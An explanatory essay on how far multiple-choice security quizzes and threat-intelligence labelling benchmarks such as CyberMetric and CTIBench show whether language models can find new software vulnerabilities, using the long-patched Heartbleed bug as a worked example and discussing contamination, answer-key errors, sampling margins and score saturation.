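# Security knowledge quizzes and real bug finding as evidence about cybersecurity language models

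## What a quiz asks and what finding a bug requires

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a passage or answer a question. Security teams use such models to summarise threat reports, sort alerts and look for flaws in code, and some developers train models further on security text to make them better at this work. Buyers and researchers want to know which model is best, and an exam is an easy way to compare them. CyberMetric is a set of multiple-choice questions about security. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) combines multiple-choice questions with tasks in which a model labels written records of vulnerabilities and attacks. Both are knowledge quizzes, which test security facts or labels without giving the model any software to examine.

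Answering questions on such a quiz is a different activity from finding a vulnerability that nobody has found before. A reader might infer from a model's high score that it knows enough to probably find one, but how well the score supports that inference depends on how much the two activities have in common.

### Vulnerabilities and their public records

MITRE, a US organisation, maintains CWE, a public catalogue of types of software weakness. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a weakness as an underlying condition that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products. A vulnerability is a case of a weakness in a specific product, which an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, to read data, change it, or stop the service).

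One example is Heartbleed, a long-patched bug in OpenSSL, a free library that many web servers use to encrypt their connections. OpenSSL's heartbeat feature lets a computer check that a connection is still alive. The computer sends a short message and a number giving the message's length, and the server sends the message back. Vulnerable versions never checked that the number matched the message's actual length. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System v3.1* (2019), a standard from a non-profit that supports security response teams, describes the attack in a worked example. The attacker attaches a large number to a tiny message, and the server returns up to 64 kB of its own memory, which may contain encryption keys or passwords. The attacker can repeat the request until the wanted secret turns up, according to *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)*, an alert from the US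 cybersecurity agency CISA. OpenSSL's advisory (2014) attributed the bug to "a missing bounds check".

Security professionals record bugs like Heartbleed in several public catalogues, and the quizzes draw many of their questions and answers from them. A CVE record gives an identifier and a short description of one known vulnerability. Heartbleed's identifier is CVE-2014-0160. A CWE entry describes a type of flaw, so many CVE records can share one. Heartbleed's type is CWE-125, "out-of-bounds read", which MITRE's *CWE-125* defines as reading data past the end, or before the beginning, of the intended buffer (the block of memory set aside for some data).

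FIRST's CVSS standard turns eight judgements about a vulnerability into a severity score from 0 to 10. FIRST judged that an attacker can exploit Heartbleed over a network, with low complexity, and without an account or any action by a user. It also judged that the damage stays within the vulnerable component, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. These judgements produce a score of 7.5, although the same bug scores 5.0 under version 2 of the standard. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* cautions that CVSS measures severity and not risk. It also explains that when a vendor announces a vulnerability without giving details, analysts assume the worst and assign 10.0. A "correct" severity score can therefore reflect a lack of public information about the vulnerability.

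NIST, the US standards institute, does much of this labelling, adding CWE labels and CVSS scores to CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The copy of Heartbleed's CVE record held by GCVE (2014), another vulnerability database, has "n/a" in the CWE field, while NIST's *CVE-2014-0160 Detail* lists CWE-125 with NIST as the source. So the label appears to be a judgement that NIST's analysts made later. NIST used to aim to analyse every CVE, but now adds details only to those that meet certain criteria. It processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still could not keep up, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). A future quiz that takes its answer key from these labels will be skewed towards the CVEs that meet NIST's criteria.

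ATT&CK, another MITRE catalogue, describes attackers' actions rather than software flaws. Alam and colleagues give the example of malware that records sound from a victim's computer, a technique ATT&CK lists as T1123, "Audio Capture".

When testing a language model, whether a bug has already been disclosed matters as much as its type. A zero-day is a vulnerability that neither the software's maintainers nor the public know about when someone finds it. An n-day has already been disclosed, usually with a fix. Heartbleed was a zero-day when Neel Mehta of Google Security found it. It became an n-day on 7 April 2014, when OpenSSL published its advisory. *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160* (Hoger, 2014), sent to a public mailing list the same day, linked to the advisory and the code change.

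Every language model has a training cutoff, the date after which little or nothing entered its training data. For any current model, that date is many years after Heartbleed, and NIST's entry alone links to dozens of pages about the bug, some of them marked as exploits. Researchers call it contamination when test questions, their answers or their sources are in the training data. If a test is contaminated, a model may reach a right answer by recalling text from training or by working it out from the material in front of it, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

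### The steps of discovery

Discovery here means finding a vulnerability from the software alone, without being given its description, fix or location. It takes six steps.

1. Choose where to look. OpenSSL is a large library and the heartbeat code is a small part of it.
2. Form a hypothesis about a flaw. Here, the code copies as many bytes as the sender claims to have sent, whatever actually arrived.
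3. Show that an attacker's input can reach the flaw. The length comes straight out of a network message, and the sender needs no account.
4. Trigger it. A heartbeat request that claims 65,535 bytes and carries one will do.
5. Confirm that it breaks a security boundary. The reply gives a stranger memory that only the server should be able to read.
6. Check that it is new, by looking for an existing CVE record, bug report or fix.

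A fuzzer, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, can trigger a bug before anyone has a hypothesis about it. The investigator then works backwards from the crash to the cause. MITRE rates fuzzing as highly effective at detecting out-of-bounds reads.

A tester can also trigger a bug without noticing it. A server under a Heartbleed attack keeps working, so FIRST scored the effect on availability as none. To detect such bugs, testers use a sanitizer, a tool built into a test version of the program that stops the program and reports an error when it misuses memory. MITRE points out that someone still has to craft an input that reaches the faulty code, and that the report covers only the error, not the original mistake that led to it.

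Turning a bug into a working attack takes additional work. The essay *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* puts finding a vulnerability, reproducing it and exploiting it on separate levels. Reproducing a bug requires only a proof of concept, which is an input or program that triggers it. Heartbleed takes unusually little extra work to exploit, because the message that triggers the bug also returns server memory. Many other memory bugs only cause a crash until someone puts in much more effort.

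### Heartbleed as five tests

A test builder could turn Heartbleed into any of the following tests, which differ in how much of the work somebody has done before the model starts.

| Test | What the model receives | What it must produce | Steps of discovery left to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question | The bug's name and four options | A letter | None |
| Labelling a description | The text of the CVE record | A CWE number | None |
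| Judging a code fragment | A few lines of code | "Vulnerable" or "safe" | Forming a hypothesis, within lines that someone else chose |
| Reproducing a described bug | The description and the unfixed code base | An input that triggers the bug | Reaching the flaw and triggering it |
| Searching a code base | The unfixed code base and no hint | A vulnerability, with proof | All six, provided the bug is new |

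The multiple-choice version might list SQL injection, out-of-bounds read, hard-coded password and cross-site scripting as possible causes of Heartbleed. A model can pick the right one because "Heartbleed" and "over-read" often appear together in its training text. It can also rule out the other three because they involve databases, logins and web pages, or guess and be right one time in four. A person who had read one good article about the bug would be just as likely to answer correctly.

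Naming the weakness in a CVE record takes less analysis than it seems to, because whoever wrote the description already understood the bug. The record for Heartbleed describes crafted packets that "trigger a buffer over-read", so the model only has to match that phrase to an entry in the CWE catalogue. "Buffer over-read" is the name of CWE-126, a subtype of CWE-125. NIST's label is the broader CWE-125, probably because the NVD has historically worked from a simplified list of weaknesses. MITRE describes Heartbleed as a chain in which an inconsistent length parameter (CWE-130) leads to CWE-126. If the grader accepts only NIST's label, a model gets no mark for CWE-126, which is more specific, or for CWE-130, which is the programmer's actual mistake. The score therefore partly measures how closely the model follows NIST's labelling habits.

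With the code fragment, the model finally sees some software. Simplified along the lines of a version at knowledge-space.pages.dev, the core of the faulty function is this:

```c
n2s(p, payload);                                     /* read the claimed length */
buffer = OPENSSL_malloc(1 + 2 + payload + padding);  /* make room for the reply */
memcpy(bp, p, payload);                              /* copy that many bytes in */
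```

The reply has enough room because the program sizes it from the length claimed in the request. But no line checks that the request really contains that many bytes, so the program can read past its end. Noticing the missing check requires real reasoning about code. However, someone has already picked these lines out of a whole library, and a random guess at the verdict is right half the time. A model can also answer "vulnerable" correctly for a wrong reason, which the grader will miss unless it checks the reason too. The fragment may not even contain enough information to decide. If an earlier function had already compared the length with the message, the same lines would be safe, and a model that sees only the fragment can't tell whether that happened.

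A model can hardly succeed by chance when it has to reproduce a described bug. It gets the description and the full source of OpenSSL 1.0.1f, and must build an input that makes the program misread memory. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* explains that CyberGym, a benchmark of this type, counts an input as a success only if it crashes the version before the fix and runs cleanly on the version after it. For Heartbleed, the model would have to trace the path from an incoming network message to the copying line, construct a request that reaches that line, and set the false length. The description points to heartbeat packets and names two source files, `d1_both.c` and `t1_lib.c`, so the model hardly has to choose where to look or work out what might be wrong. It also doesn't have to determine whether the crash matters to security or whether anyone has already reported it.

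Without the description, the model has only OpenSSL 1.0.1f and an instruction to look for vulnerabilities. It has no options to eliminate and no file to start from, and it has to decide which suspicions are worth pursuing. The task has the form of discovery, but with Heartbleed as the target it isn't discovery, because a current model's training text almost certainly identified this version of OpenSSL as the one with the heartbeat bug, and the model can go straight to the right function. The task also can't include establishing that the bug is new, since it has been public since 2014. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes CyberGym's no-description setting as simulating a zero-day. "Simulating" is accurate, because removing the description from the prompt doesn't remove what the model learned about the bug in training. A cleaner test needs a bug that nobody had disclosed by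 the training cutoff, or better, one that nobody knew about at all.

### Construct validity

Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. A test can fall short by leaving out parts of that ability or by rewarding something unrelated to it. The multiple-choice question about Heartbleed has both problems as a test of discovery, since it involves none of the six steps and a model can answer it correctly by recall or elimination. It is still a fine test of whether a model knows what Heartbleed was. Validity depends on how a score is used, so a quiz that is valid for choosing a study assistant can be invalid for choosing a bug hunter.

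There is some reason to infer from a high quiz score that a model can find bugs. Among people, exam results and practical skill are probably correlated to some degree, because years of security work tend to build both. Finding bugs also takes knowledge. Someone who didn't know what an out-of-bounds read is would struggle to think of looking for a bug like Heartbleed.

Neither point applies easily to language models. The human pattern depends on how humans learn, and a model can learn every published explanation of Heartbleed without ever searching a code base. The argument from ingredients supports, at most, treating a very low score as a bad sign, and even that depends on what the questions cover. A model could spot the missing check in OpenSSL without knowing that MITRE classifies the resulting flaw as CWE-125.

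Better evidence would show that quiz scores predict which models find bugs, ideally bugs disclosed after the models' training cutoffs. A correlation alone wouldn't be enough, because newer and larger models tend to do better at most things. Quiz scores and bug finding could rise together even if the scores added no information beyond a model's size and release date. A sharper test would compare a single model before and after extra training on security text to see whether its bug finding improves along with its quiz score.

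## Multiple-choice exams of security knowledge

MMLU, a general-knowledge exam from 2021, has a section on computer security. One question asks what exploiting the Heartbleed bug permits. The right answer is a read outside the bounds of a buffer, and the wrong options are overwriting cryptographic keys in memory, code injection and a format string attack. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) uses this question as a sample. CyberMetric has thousands of multiple-choice questions, all of them about security.

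### Building CyberMetric

*CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024) describes a process carried out mostly by language models, with people checking part of the output.

1. The team extracted the text of more than 100,000 pages of NIST standards, research papers, books and RFCs (the documents that define internet protocols). They cut it into pieces of 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words.
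2. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, wrote ten questions from each piece, each with four options and a marked answer. This produced 11,000 questions.
3. Falcon-180B screened the questions for language and relevance and removed 1.7% of them. Human reviewers spent 30 hours removing another 2.3%.
4. A grammar model flagged clumsy English, and Falcon-180B looked for questions that made no sense without the source, such as those beginning "According to Figure 1".
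5. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mixtral judged whether the marked answer to each of the remaining 10,470 questions was correct.
6. Human experts reviewed the questions that these three models had flagged. With the faulty and redundant ones gone, 10,000 remained.

The last step took more than 200 hours and revealed many faults. Some questions had more than one right answer. Others were out of date. For example, Apache was the most common web server in 2015, but by 2024 it was Nginx. Some of the published sources were wrong.

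A human expert reviewed a wrong answer only if a checking model disagreed with it, so an error shared by all the models could go uncorrected. Suppose GPT-3.5 misread a passage and marked B when the right answer was A. If GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mixtral all make the same mistake, they approve B, and the question enters the exam with a wrong key. The same models then take the exam and each earn a mark for B, while a model that correctly chooses A loses one.

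The five highest scorers on the 2,000-question version were GPT-4o, Mixtral, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and Falcon-180B. Four of them were used to make the exam, and GPT-4-turbo is closely related to another model that was. This may have given them an advantage, but they were also among the most capable of the 25 models compared and might well have led anyway. Gemini-pro 1.0, which was not used to make the exam, came third on the full 10,000 questions.

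Tihanyi and colleagues estimate that 2–3% of the 10,000 questions still have faults. If so, errors that a model shares with the answer key can add at most two or three points to its score, but GPT-4o and Mixtral are only 1.9 points apart on this version. As evidence that the key is sound, the researchers point out that models score nearly as well on the 10,000 questions as on two smaller versions, of 80 and 500 questions, which specialists with at least ten years' experience checked in full. Much lower scores on the 10,000 questions would have exposed a bad key, but the comparison can't detect errors that the models share with the key, because those errors raise their scores.

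Researchers disagree about how much human checking the larger versions received. Kassianik and colleagues used only the 500-question version because they believed the larger ones had no additional human validation. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026) calls the 2,000-question version "expert-validated". The steps above suggest something in between, since people read the flagged questions and a sample of the others but probably didn't check every answer.

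Newer exams have the same problem. In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) built an exam of 30,000 multiple-choice questions. Two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, wrote and checked the questions, and people audited random samples.

### What the questions cover

The largest category in CyberMetric, with 2,000 questions, covers NIST guidelines and RFCs. Four categories have 1,500 questions each: cryptography; information security and governance; compliance and disaster recovery; and cloud security and identity management. Network and internet-of-things security has 1,000, and so does penetration testing, which is attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

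Half of the exam is therefore about governance, compliance and the contents of standards documents. The exam has no category for source code review, memory safety, fuzzing or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source). Some questions on these subjects may fall under penetration testing, but that category is only a tenth of the exam.

The questions that human participants found hardest include which document contains the recommendation for elliptic curve cryptography and what the primary goal of an information security governance strategy is. Someone could spend a career finding memory bugs without knowing either answer.

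Most of the exam tests knowledge of what a document recommends, but a few questions require working something out. One asks for the XOR of two six-digit binary numbers, which compares them digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ. Tihanyi and colleagues found that models without a calculator or other tools often failed at such precise calculations.

### The 2024 results

Tihanyi and colleagues tested 25 models on the exam in 2024. GPT-4o scored 96.25% on the 80-question version and 88.89% on the full 10,000 questions. Thirty volunteers also took the short version and were told not to look anything up. The paper reports an average of about 72% for the 19 participants with security experience, although the individual scores it lists average about 75%. The nine beginners averaged about 47%. The best human score was 88.75%, from someone with a PhD and several professional certifications.

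The other two volunteers had no security experience, yet they scored 87.50% and 83.75%. The researchers became suspicious, found that both had used GPT-3.5, and disqualified them. Of the two volunteers' wrong answers, 92% matched GPT-3.5's.

One of the two scored 87.50%, exactly the same as a participant with a PhD and more than ten years in the field. The researchers could tell them apart only because they knew the participants' backgrounds. A person who scored 87.50% honestly would probably have had years of practice, but GPT-3.5 had none. This accidental experiment shows that interpreting a model's score as if a person had earned it can be badly misleading, though it doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 was bad at finding bugs.

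Tihanyi and colleagues write that their dataset is "not suitable for drawing general conclusions about machine versus human intelligence", intuition or problem-solving, because it covers only answering knowledge questions.

### Guessing, sampling error and the ceiling

Random guessing on four-option questions earns 25%, so a raw score overstates what the test-taker knows. Suppose a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. Its expected score is

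*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which rearranges to *k* = (*s* − 1/4)/(3/4).

This correction lowers GPT-4o's score from 96.25% to 95%. It reduces lower scores more, taking the experienced participants from 72% to 63% and the beginners from 47% to 29%. It never changes the order of the models, because it multiplies every gap between scores by 4/3.

Assuming blind guessing gives a generous estimate of what a model knows. If the model can always narrow the options to two, it will guess right half the time, and a score of 96.25% then implies that it knows 92.5% of the answers. At the other end of the table, the small model Phi-3-mini scored just 5%, far below what random guessing would earn, so ignorance can't explain its score. Most likely, the model rarely gave its answer in the form that the grading script expected, in which case its score would measure formatting.

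Then there is the luck of which questions happen to be on the exam. If the 80 questions are a random sample from a much larger pool, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*),

where *n* is the number of questions. For GPT-4o it comes to about 4 points, so the range runs from 92% to slightly over 100%. An impossible upper end is a sign that this simple formula breaks down near the ceiling. Wilson's method, which copes better there, gives a range of roughly 89.5% to 98.7%.

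These margins make it hard to rank strong models. GPT-4o answered 77 of the 80 questions correctly, so a newer model that gets all 80 right beats it by only three. If two equally good models disagreed on three questions, all three disagreements would favour the same model a quarter of the time, as often as three coin tosses all land the same way. By the conventional 5% standard, a model needs at least six disagreements, all in its favour, before its lead counts as more than luck. A newer model can beat GPT-4o on at most three questions, so no score on this version can show that a model knows more than GPT-4o did in 2024.

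The same reasoning applies to Mixtral, which scored 92.50% and also trailed by three questions. A leaderboard would put it clearly below GPT-4o, but the data don't support that.

The sampling margin is smaller on longer exams, at about 2 points for 500 questions with a score of 95% and 0.6 points for 10,000 questions with GPT-4o's score. But making an exam longer doesn't remove faulty questions, and a 2–3% share of faulty questions is several times the 0.6-point margin. Models also give different answers on different runs. Tihanyi and colleagues ran their models at a setting that allows a lot of randomness, and warn that the same model's score can move by 3–4 points. Kassianik and colleagues used a less random setting and averaged ten runs, and their standard deviations on the 500 questions were one point or less. Averaging repeated runs is good practice, but it reduces only the noise from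 the model, because every run uses the same 500 questions.

### Four other exams

SecEval (2023), SecQA (2023) and SecBench (2024) are similar to CyberMetric. SecQA is much smaller than CyberMetric and has two levels of difficulty, and SecBench is much larger. The computer security section of MMLU is older than all of them.

| Exam | Questions | Source | Who wrote them | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
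| SecEval | Over 2,000 | Textbooks, official documentation, industry standards | GPT-4 | Multiple choice |
| SecQA | Between about 120 and 200, by different counts | One textbook | Two customised GPTs | Multiple choice |
| SecBench | 47,910 | A question-writing contest and open sources | Largely people | 44,823 multiple choice, 3,087 short answer |
| MMLU computer security | 100 | Part of a general exam | People | Multiple choice |

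SecBench avoids some of CyberMetric's problems because most of its questions come from a contest for human authors. However, GPT-4 labelled the questions, and GPT-4o-mini grades the short answers. The contest took place in Chinese, so about 80% of the multiple-choice questions and 97% of the short-answer questions are in Chinese.

SecEval covers the subjects closest to bug finding, because its nine areas include software security and memory safety, but it too tests only knowledge.

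The two small exams have too few questions to rank models reliably. With 100 questions, a score of 86% has a margin of error of almost 7 points. Kassianik and colleagues left out the MMLU section and SecQA for this reason. They also left out SecEval, saying that models of very different sizes scored about the same on it.

### How much room is left

*CyberCertBench* (2026) compares 11 models and finds that the best ones approach or reach perfect scores on the 80-question CyberMetric and on MMLU's computer security section. The best models fall further short of perfect scores on the other exams. Suryanto and colleagues tested GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, and two much smaller open models with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

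| Exam | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric, 500 questions | 95.6% | 91.8% | 88.6% |
| SecBench, English | 87.5% | 84.2% | 73.3% |
| MMLU computer security | 86.0% | 84.0% | 76.0% |
| SecEval | 83.0% | 76.2% | 65.5% |

On CyberMetric, a model small enough to run on a good home computer scores within 7 points of GPT-5. Levi and colleagues found that general-purpose models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters all scored between 87% and 93% on the 2,000-question version, and that extra security training changed scores by less than 1.5 points. Scores on general exams are also approaching the maximum. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports this for the easier benchmarks in a collection dominated by science and mathematics.

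Some of the 17 points between a score of 83% on SecEval and a perfect score may not be real room for improvement. Published scores for the same model on the same exam differ too much to be sure. Kassianik and colleagues cite 86% on SecEval for Llama 3.1-8B, while Suryanto and colleagues measured 54% for the base model and 35% for the version trained to follow instructions. Suryanto and colleagues measured 83% for GPT-5, while *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 70%. The teams may have used different subsets, prompts or rules for extracting the answer. Whatever the cause, the 13-point difference for GPT-5 is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B in the table, so scores from different papers shouldn't be ranked together.

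CyberMetric's longer version may have a similar problem. GPT-4o got 88.89% on all 10,000 questions in 2024. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues gave the first 4,500 of them to five later models, and all five scored between 87% and 89%, with GPT-5 last. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, but newer models should have gained a few points if the questions GPT-4o missed tested ordinary knowledge. Many of those questions may have outdated answers or ambiguous wording, or depend on facts that only one document contains. An audit of the questions that strong models get wrong would settle this.

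Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also gave four of the five models hands-on exercises, including 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles. These puzzles typically require the solver to break a deliberately weak program or system to obtain a hidden piece of text.

| Model | CyberMetric, 4,500 questions | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89% | 31% |
| alias0 | 88% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 10% |
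| GPT-5 | 87% | 28% |

A buyer who went by the exam would treat the four models as interchangeable or rank GPT-5 last, but GPT-5 solved almost three times as many of the capture-the-flag puzzles as Qwen3-32B. The first two models belong to the company that ran the tests, and with just 35 puzzles the margins of error are wide. Solving these puzzles also differs from finding unknown bugs, because somebody planted the weakness and the solver knows it is there. Still, the result is what one would expect if the exam had stopped measuring anything that separates these models.

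One response to a saturated exam is to write a harder one. CyberCertBench includes questions from specialised professional certifications, on which models' scores spread out again. Taking 80% as a typical pass mark, top models comfortably pass the Cisco exam, but they do far worse on questions about ISA/IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, and on a Fortinet exam about procedures for that company's own products. These exams are harder because they test more specialised facts. They can rank models again, but they involve no more of the steps of finding a vulnerability than the easier exam did.

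### What the exams are good for

Multiple-choice exams are very cheap to run because a script grades them by comparing letters. An evaluator can test a new model on thousands of questions without setting up vulnerable software or paying an expert to read the answers. Anyone can repeat the test with the same questions, so these exams are useful for catching mistakes during development. If a model's score falls from 90% to 75% after an update, something has probably gone wrong, and the developer can find out the same day.

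Multiple-choice exams are also reasonably valid tests for some jobs. A company that wants an assistant to explain standards, answer staff questions about policy or help students revise for a certification needs a model that knows the material. An exam tests something close to that work, especially if the questions match the company's field. An operator of industrial machinery would learn more from a model's score on questions about ISA/IEC 62443 than from its score on CyberMetric.

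A model's wrong answers can be more useful than its total score. One CyberMetric question asks how often people should change their passwords. Many older guidelines recommended every 30 days, but NIST now advises against routine changes unless there is evidence of a compromise. Tihanyi and colleagues found that only a few models got this right. Getting it wrong is a serious failure for a model that will advise a company on its password policy.

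## Threat-intelligence tests on written records

In cyber threat intelligence (CTI), security teams collect reports about attackers, malicious software and newly disclosed vulnerabilities, and analysts turn those reports into something a company can act on. Answering multiple-choice questions is at most a small part of this work, so Alam and colleagues used that format for only one of the five tasks in CTIBench. In the other four, the model reads a written record and assigns it a label, a score or a name.

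### The five tasks

| Task | What the model receives | What it must produce | Metric | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-MCQ (knowledge questions) | A question and four options | A letter | Share correct | 2,500 |
| CTI-RCM (root cause mapping) | A CVE description | A CWE number | Share correct | 1,000 |
| CTI-VSP (severity prediction) | A CVE description | The eight CVSS judgements | Mean error in the severity score | 1,000 |
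| CTI-ATE (attack technique extraction) | A description of malware | ATT&CK technique identifiers | F1 | 60 |
| CTI-TAA (threat actor attribution) | A threat report with the names removed | The group responsible | Share correct, and share correct or plausible | 50 |

GPT-4o drafted most of the CTI-MCQ questions from web pages about attackers, weaknesses and standards, and human annotators checked about 3,000 of them against the source pages. Alam and colleagues report a final set of 2,500 questions, but the sources they list (1,578 questions from MITRE, 750 from CWE, 40 collected by hand and 32 from standards and frameworks) add up to 2,400. The error is probably in the breakdown, since Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, scored 2,500 questions from the released data. With either total, more than 90% of the questions come from catalogues that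 MITRE publishes.

Some questions depend on the exact wording of a catalogue entry. One asks how the Clop ransomware avoids detection in a sandbox, an isolated machine on which analysts run suspicious programs. The correct answer in the key is "Using the sleep command". "Calling NtDelayExecution" is marked wrong, although NtDelayExecution is the internal Windows function that puts a program to sleep. All five models in the 2024 study got this question wrong. They also all wrongly chose "Use canonicalized data" for a question, shown online by the Stanford AIMS Lab, about which mitigation strategy aims to create an allowlist for valid input. The answer in the key is probably "Assume all input is malicious", because many CWE entries begin their advice on allowlists with that sentence, so even a programmer who had written allowlists for years could easily get the question wrong.

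If the questions required much thought, models should do better when told to reason before answering. Alam and colleagues tried this. GPT-3.5's score rose from 54.1% to 59.2%, Llama 3 8B's fell from 61.3% to 55.8%, and the other three models' scores changed by less than a point. The researchers hypothesize that the task relies mainly on memorization. That fits the questions about Clop and allowlists, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it appears, because GPT-4 wrote about 42 tokens per question even when the prompt asked for a single letter, so its first run may already have included some reasoning.

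For CTI-VSP, a program turns the model's eight judgements into a severity score, and the metric is the average distance between that score and the official one. This hides some serious misreadings, because CVSS gives a high impact on confidentiality the same weight as a high impact on availability. A model that mistook Heartbleed for a bug that merely crashes the server would still get the official score of 7.5. Some of the judgements also can't be made reliably from the description alone. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that accurate scoring needs further material, such as technical documentation or an analysis of the exploit. The models they tested did worst on the privileges an attacker needs, the scope of the damage, and the effects on confidentiality and integrity, which suggests that the descriptions often leave these out.

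CTI-ATE uses F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) with the detection rate (the share of the right answers that it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

One description covers Janicab, a malicious program for Macs that recorded audio, took screenshots, restarted itself through a scheduled job, and used a valid Apple developer identity to look trustworthy. The answer key contains one technique for each of these four behaviours. A model that lists audio capture, screen capture and one wrong technique would have a precision of 2/3, a detection rate of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.57, even though it found only the two behaviours that the text describes most plainly.

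Attribution is harder to mark because security companies give the same group different names. For a report on CHRYSENE, GPT-4 answered "OilRig", an alias for the same group, and earned full credit. For a report on MuddyWater, it answered APT35, a different group that also has links to Iran and uses similar methods. The researchers counted that answer as plausible but not correct.

### Starting where discovery ends

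Of these tasks, CTI-RCM sounds the most like finding bugs, because "root cause mapping" suggests investigating what went wrong. Alam and colleagues illustrate it with CVE-2018-15506, a vulnerability in the media-streaming program BubbleUPnP. The flaw involves XML, a common text format for data. An XML document can contain a reference, called an external entity, to an outside file. If a program fetches that file without checking, an attacker who sends it such a document can read files on the victim's machine.

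The CVE description already describes the program as "vulnerable to an XML External Entity Processing (XXE) attack". In MITRE's guidance, which Alam and colleagues reproduce, the analyst ignores the sentences about what attackers can do, searches the CWE catalogue for "XXE", and opens the result, CWE-611, "Improper Restriction of XML External Entity Reference". That entry lists XXE as an alternate term, which confirms the match. A text search is enough in this case, although Alam and colleagues call the task very nuanced and say it requires deep understanding.

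The sample records in two later papers are just as direct. *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025), a successor to CTIBench, gives a description that names cross-site request forgery, and the right answer is the CWE entry "Cross-Site Request Forgery". *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training threat-intelligence models, gives one that mentions an out-of-bounds write, and the answer is "Out-of-bounds Write". Researchers tend to pick clear examples for their papers, and models get enough records wrong to show that many are less obvious. Still, accuracy on CTI-RCM generally rose with the length of the description, up to about 54–69 words, and then fell for the longest ones. This would be expected if models depend on clues in the text and choose wrongly when it mentions several weaknesses.

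Whoever found the BubbleUPnP bug had no such text. They had to pick out the code that handles messages from other devices, suspect that its XML parser would follow external references, send it a document to test this, and check the response. Only then could anyone write the record. The task therefore covers only work that comes after discovery, and a model could get every item right without being able to find a bug.

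The other tasks with written records also begin after people have done some of the analysis. Someone has to work out what an attacker can do with a bug before anyone can describe its severity, and investigators have to take malware apart before they can report its techniques. In the Janicab example, the text even comes from the malware's page in ATT&CK, the same catalogue that supplies the answers.

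### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The first five rows below are the results Alam and colleagues published in 2024. The last two are from runs Berriche and colleagues did in April and May 2026, following CTIBench's released procedure.

| Model | CTI-MCQ | CTI-RCM | CTI-VSP error | CTI-ATE F1 | CTI-TAA correct | CTI-TAA correct or plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 1.31 | 0.64 | 52% | 86% |
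| Llama 3 70B | 65.7% | 65.9% | 1.83 | 0.47 | 52% | 80% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 65.4% | 66.6% | 1.09 | 0.46 | 38% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.3% | 44.7% | 1.91 | 0.16 | 28% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.1% | 67.2% | 1.57 | 0.31 | 44% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 74.0% | 0.98 | – | 74% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.6% | 75.5% | 0.80 | – | 86% | 94% |

The F1 column is blank for 2026 because the later team measured accuracy on CTI-ATE instead. GPT-5.4 got three of the 60 items right (5.0%) and Sonnet 4.6 got five (8.3%). These figures can't be compared with F1 scores, which give partial credit for an incomplete list.

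Attribution scores improved most, but the test has only 50 reports, so the margin of error on GPT-4's 52% is about 14 points. Some of the reports may also have been in the later models' training data. The original paper compared reports from before and after the models' training cutoffs, and its results suggest that memorization helps on this task.

Scores on root cause mapping have hardly changed. Sonnet 4.6 beats GPT-4 by 3.5 points, and each score has a margin of error of almost 3. On AthenaBench's version of the task, which uses different records, GPT-4o scored 71.3%, GPT-5 71.6% and GPT-5.4 71.0%. Ambiguous labels may explain part of the lack of progress. If many records fit several CWE entries, as Heartbleed's does, even a perfect reader would score well below 100%. If several experts labeled the same sample independently, their rate of agreement would suggest the highest realistic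 score.

RedSage-Qwen3, a security-trained model with only 8 billion parameters, scored 78.0% on CTI-RCM in the 2026 runs, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, though it is far weaker than them on most of the other tasks. Knowing how NIST assigns labels seems to matter more on this test than general ability.

### The case for labelling records

Alam and colleagues designed CTIBench for analysts' work, where labels matter a great deal, and never claimed that it measures bug finding. A company with thousands of programs can't read every new CVE record closely. It needs to know which ones are severe, which kinds of mistake keep recurring, and which attack techniques its defences should cover. Alam and colleagues point out that good root cause mapping guides investment and policy on preventing whole classes of weakness. The NVD's backlog shows that people can't keep up with the labelling, so a model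 that did it reliably would be useful even if it never found a bug.

The strict answer format also matters in practice because, as Alam and colleagues explain in *Minerva*, other software reads these labels automatically, and a small mistake in an identifier can break the next step or spread false information. A database can't sort records by a phrase like "some kind of memory error", even if the analyst who wrote it understood the record.

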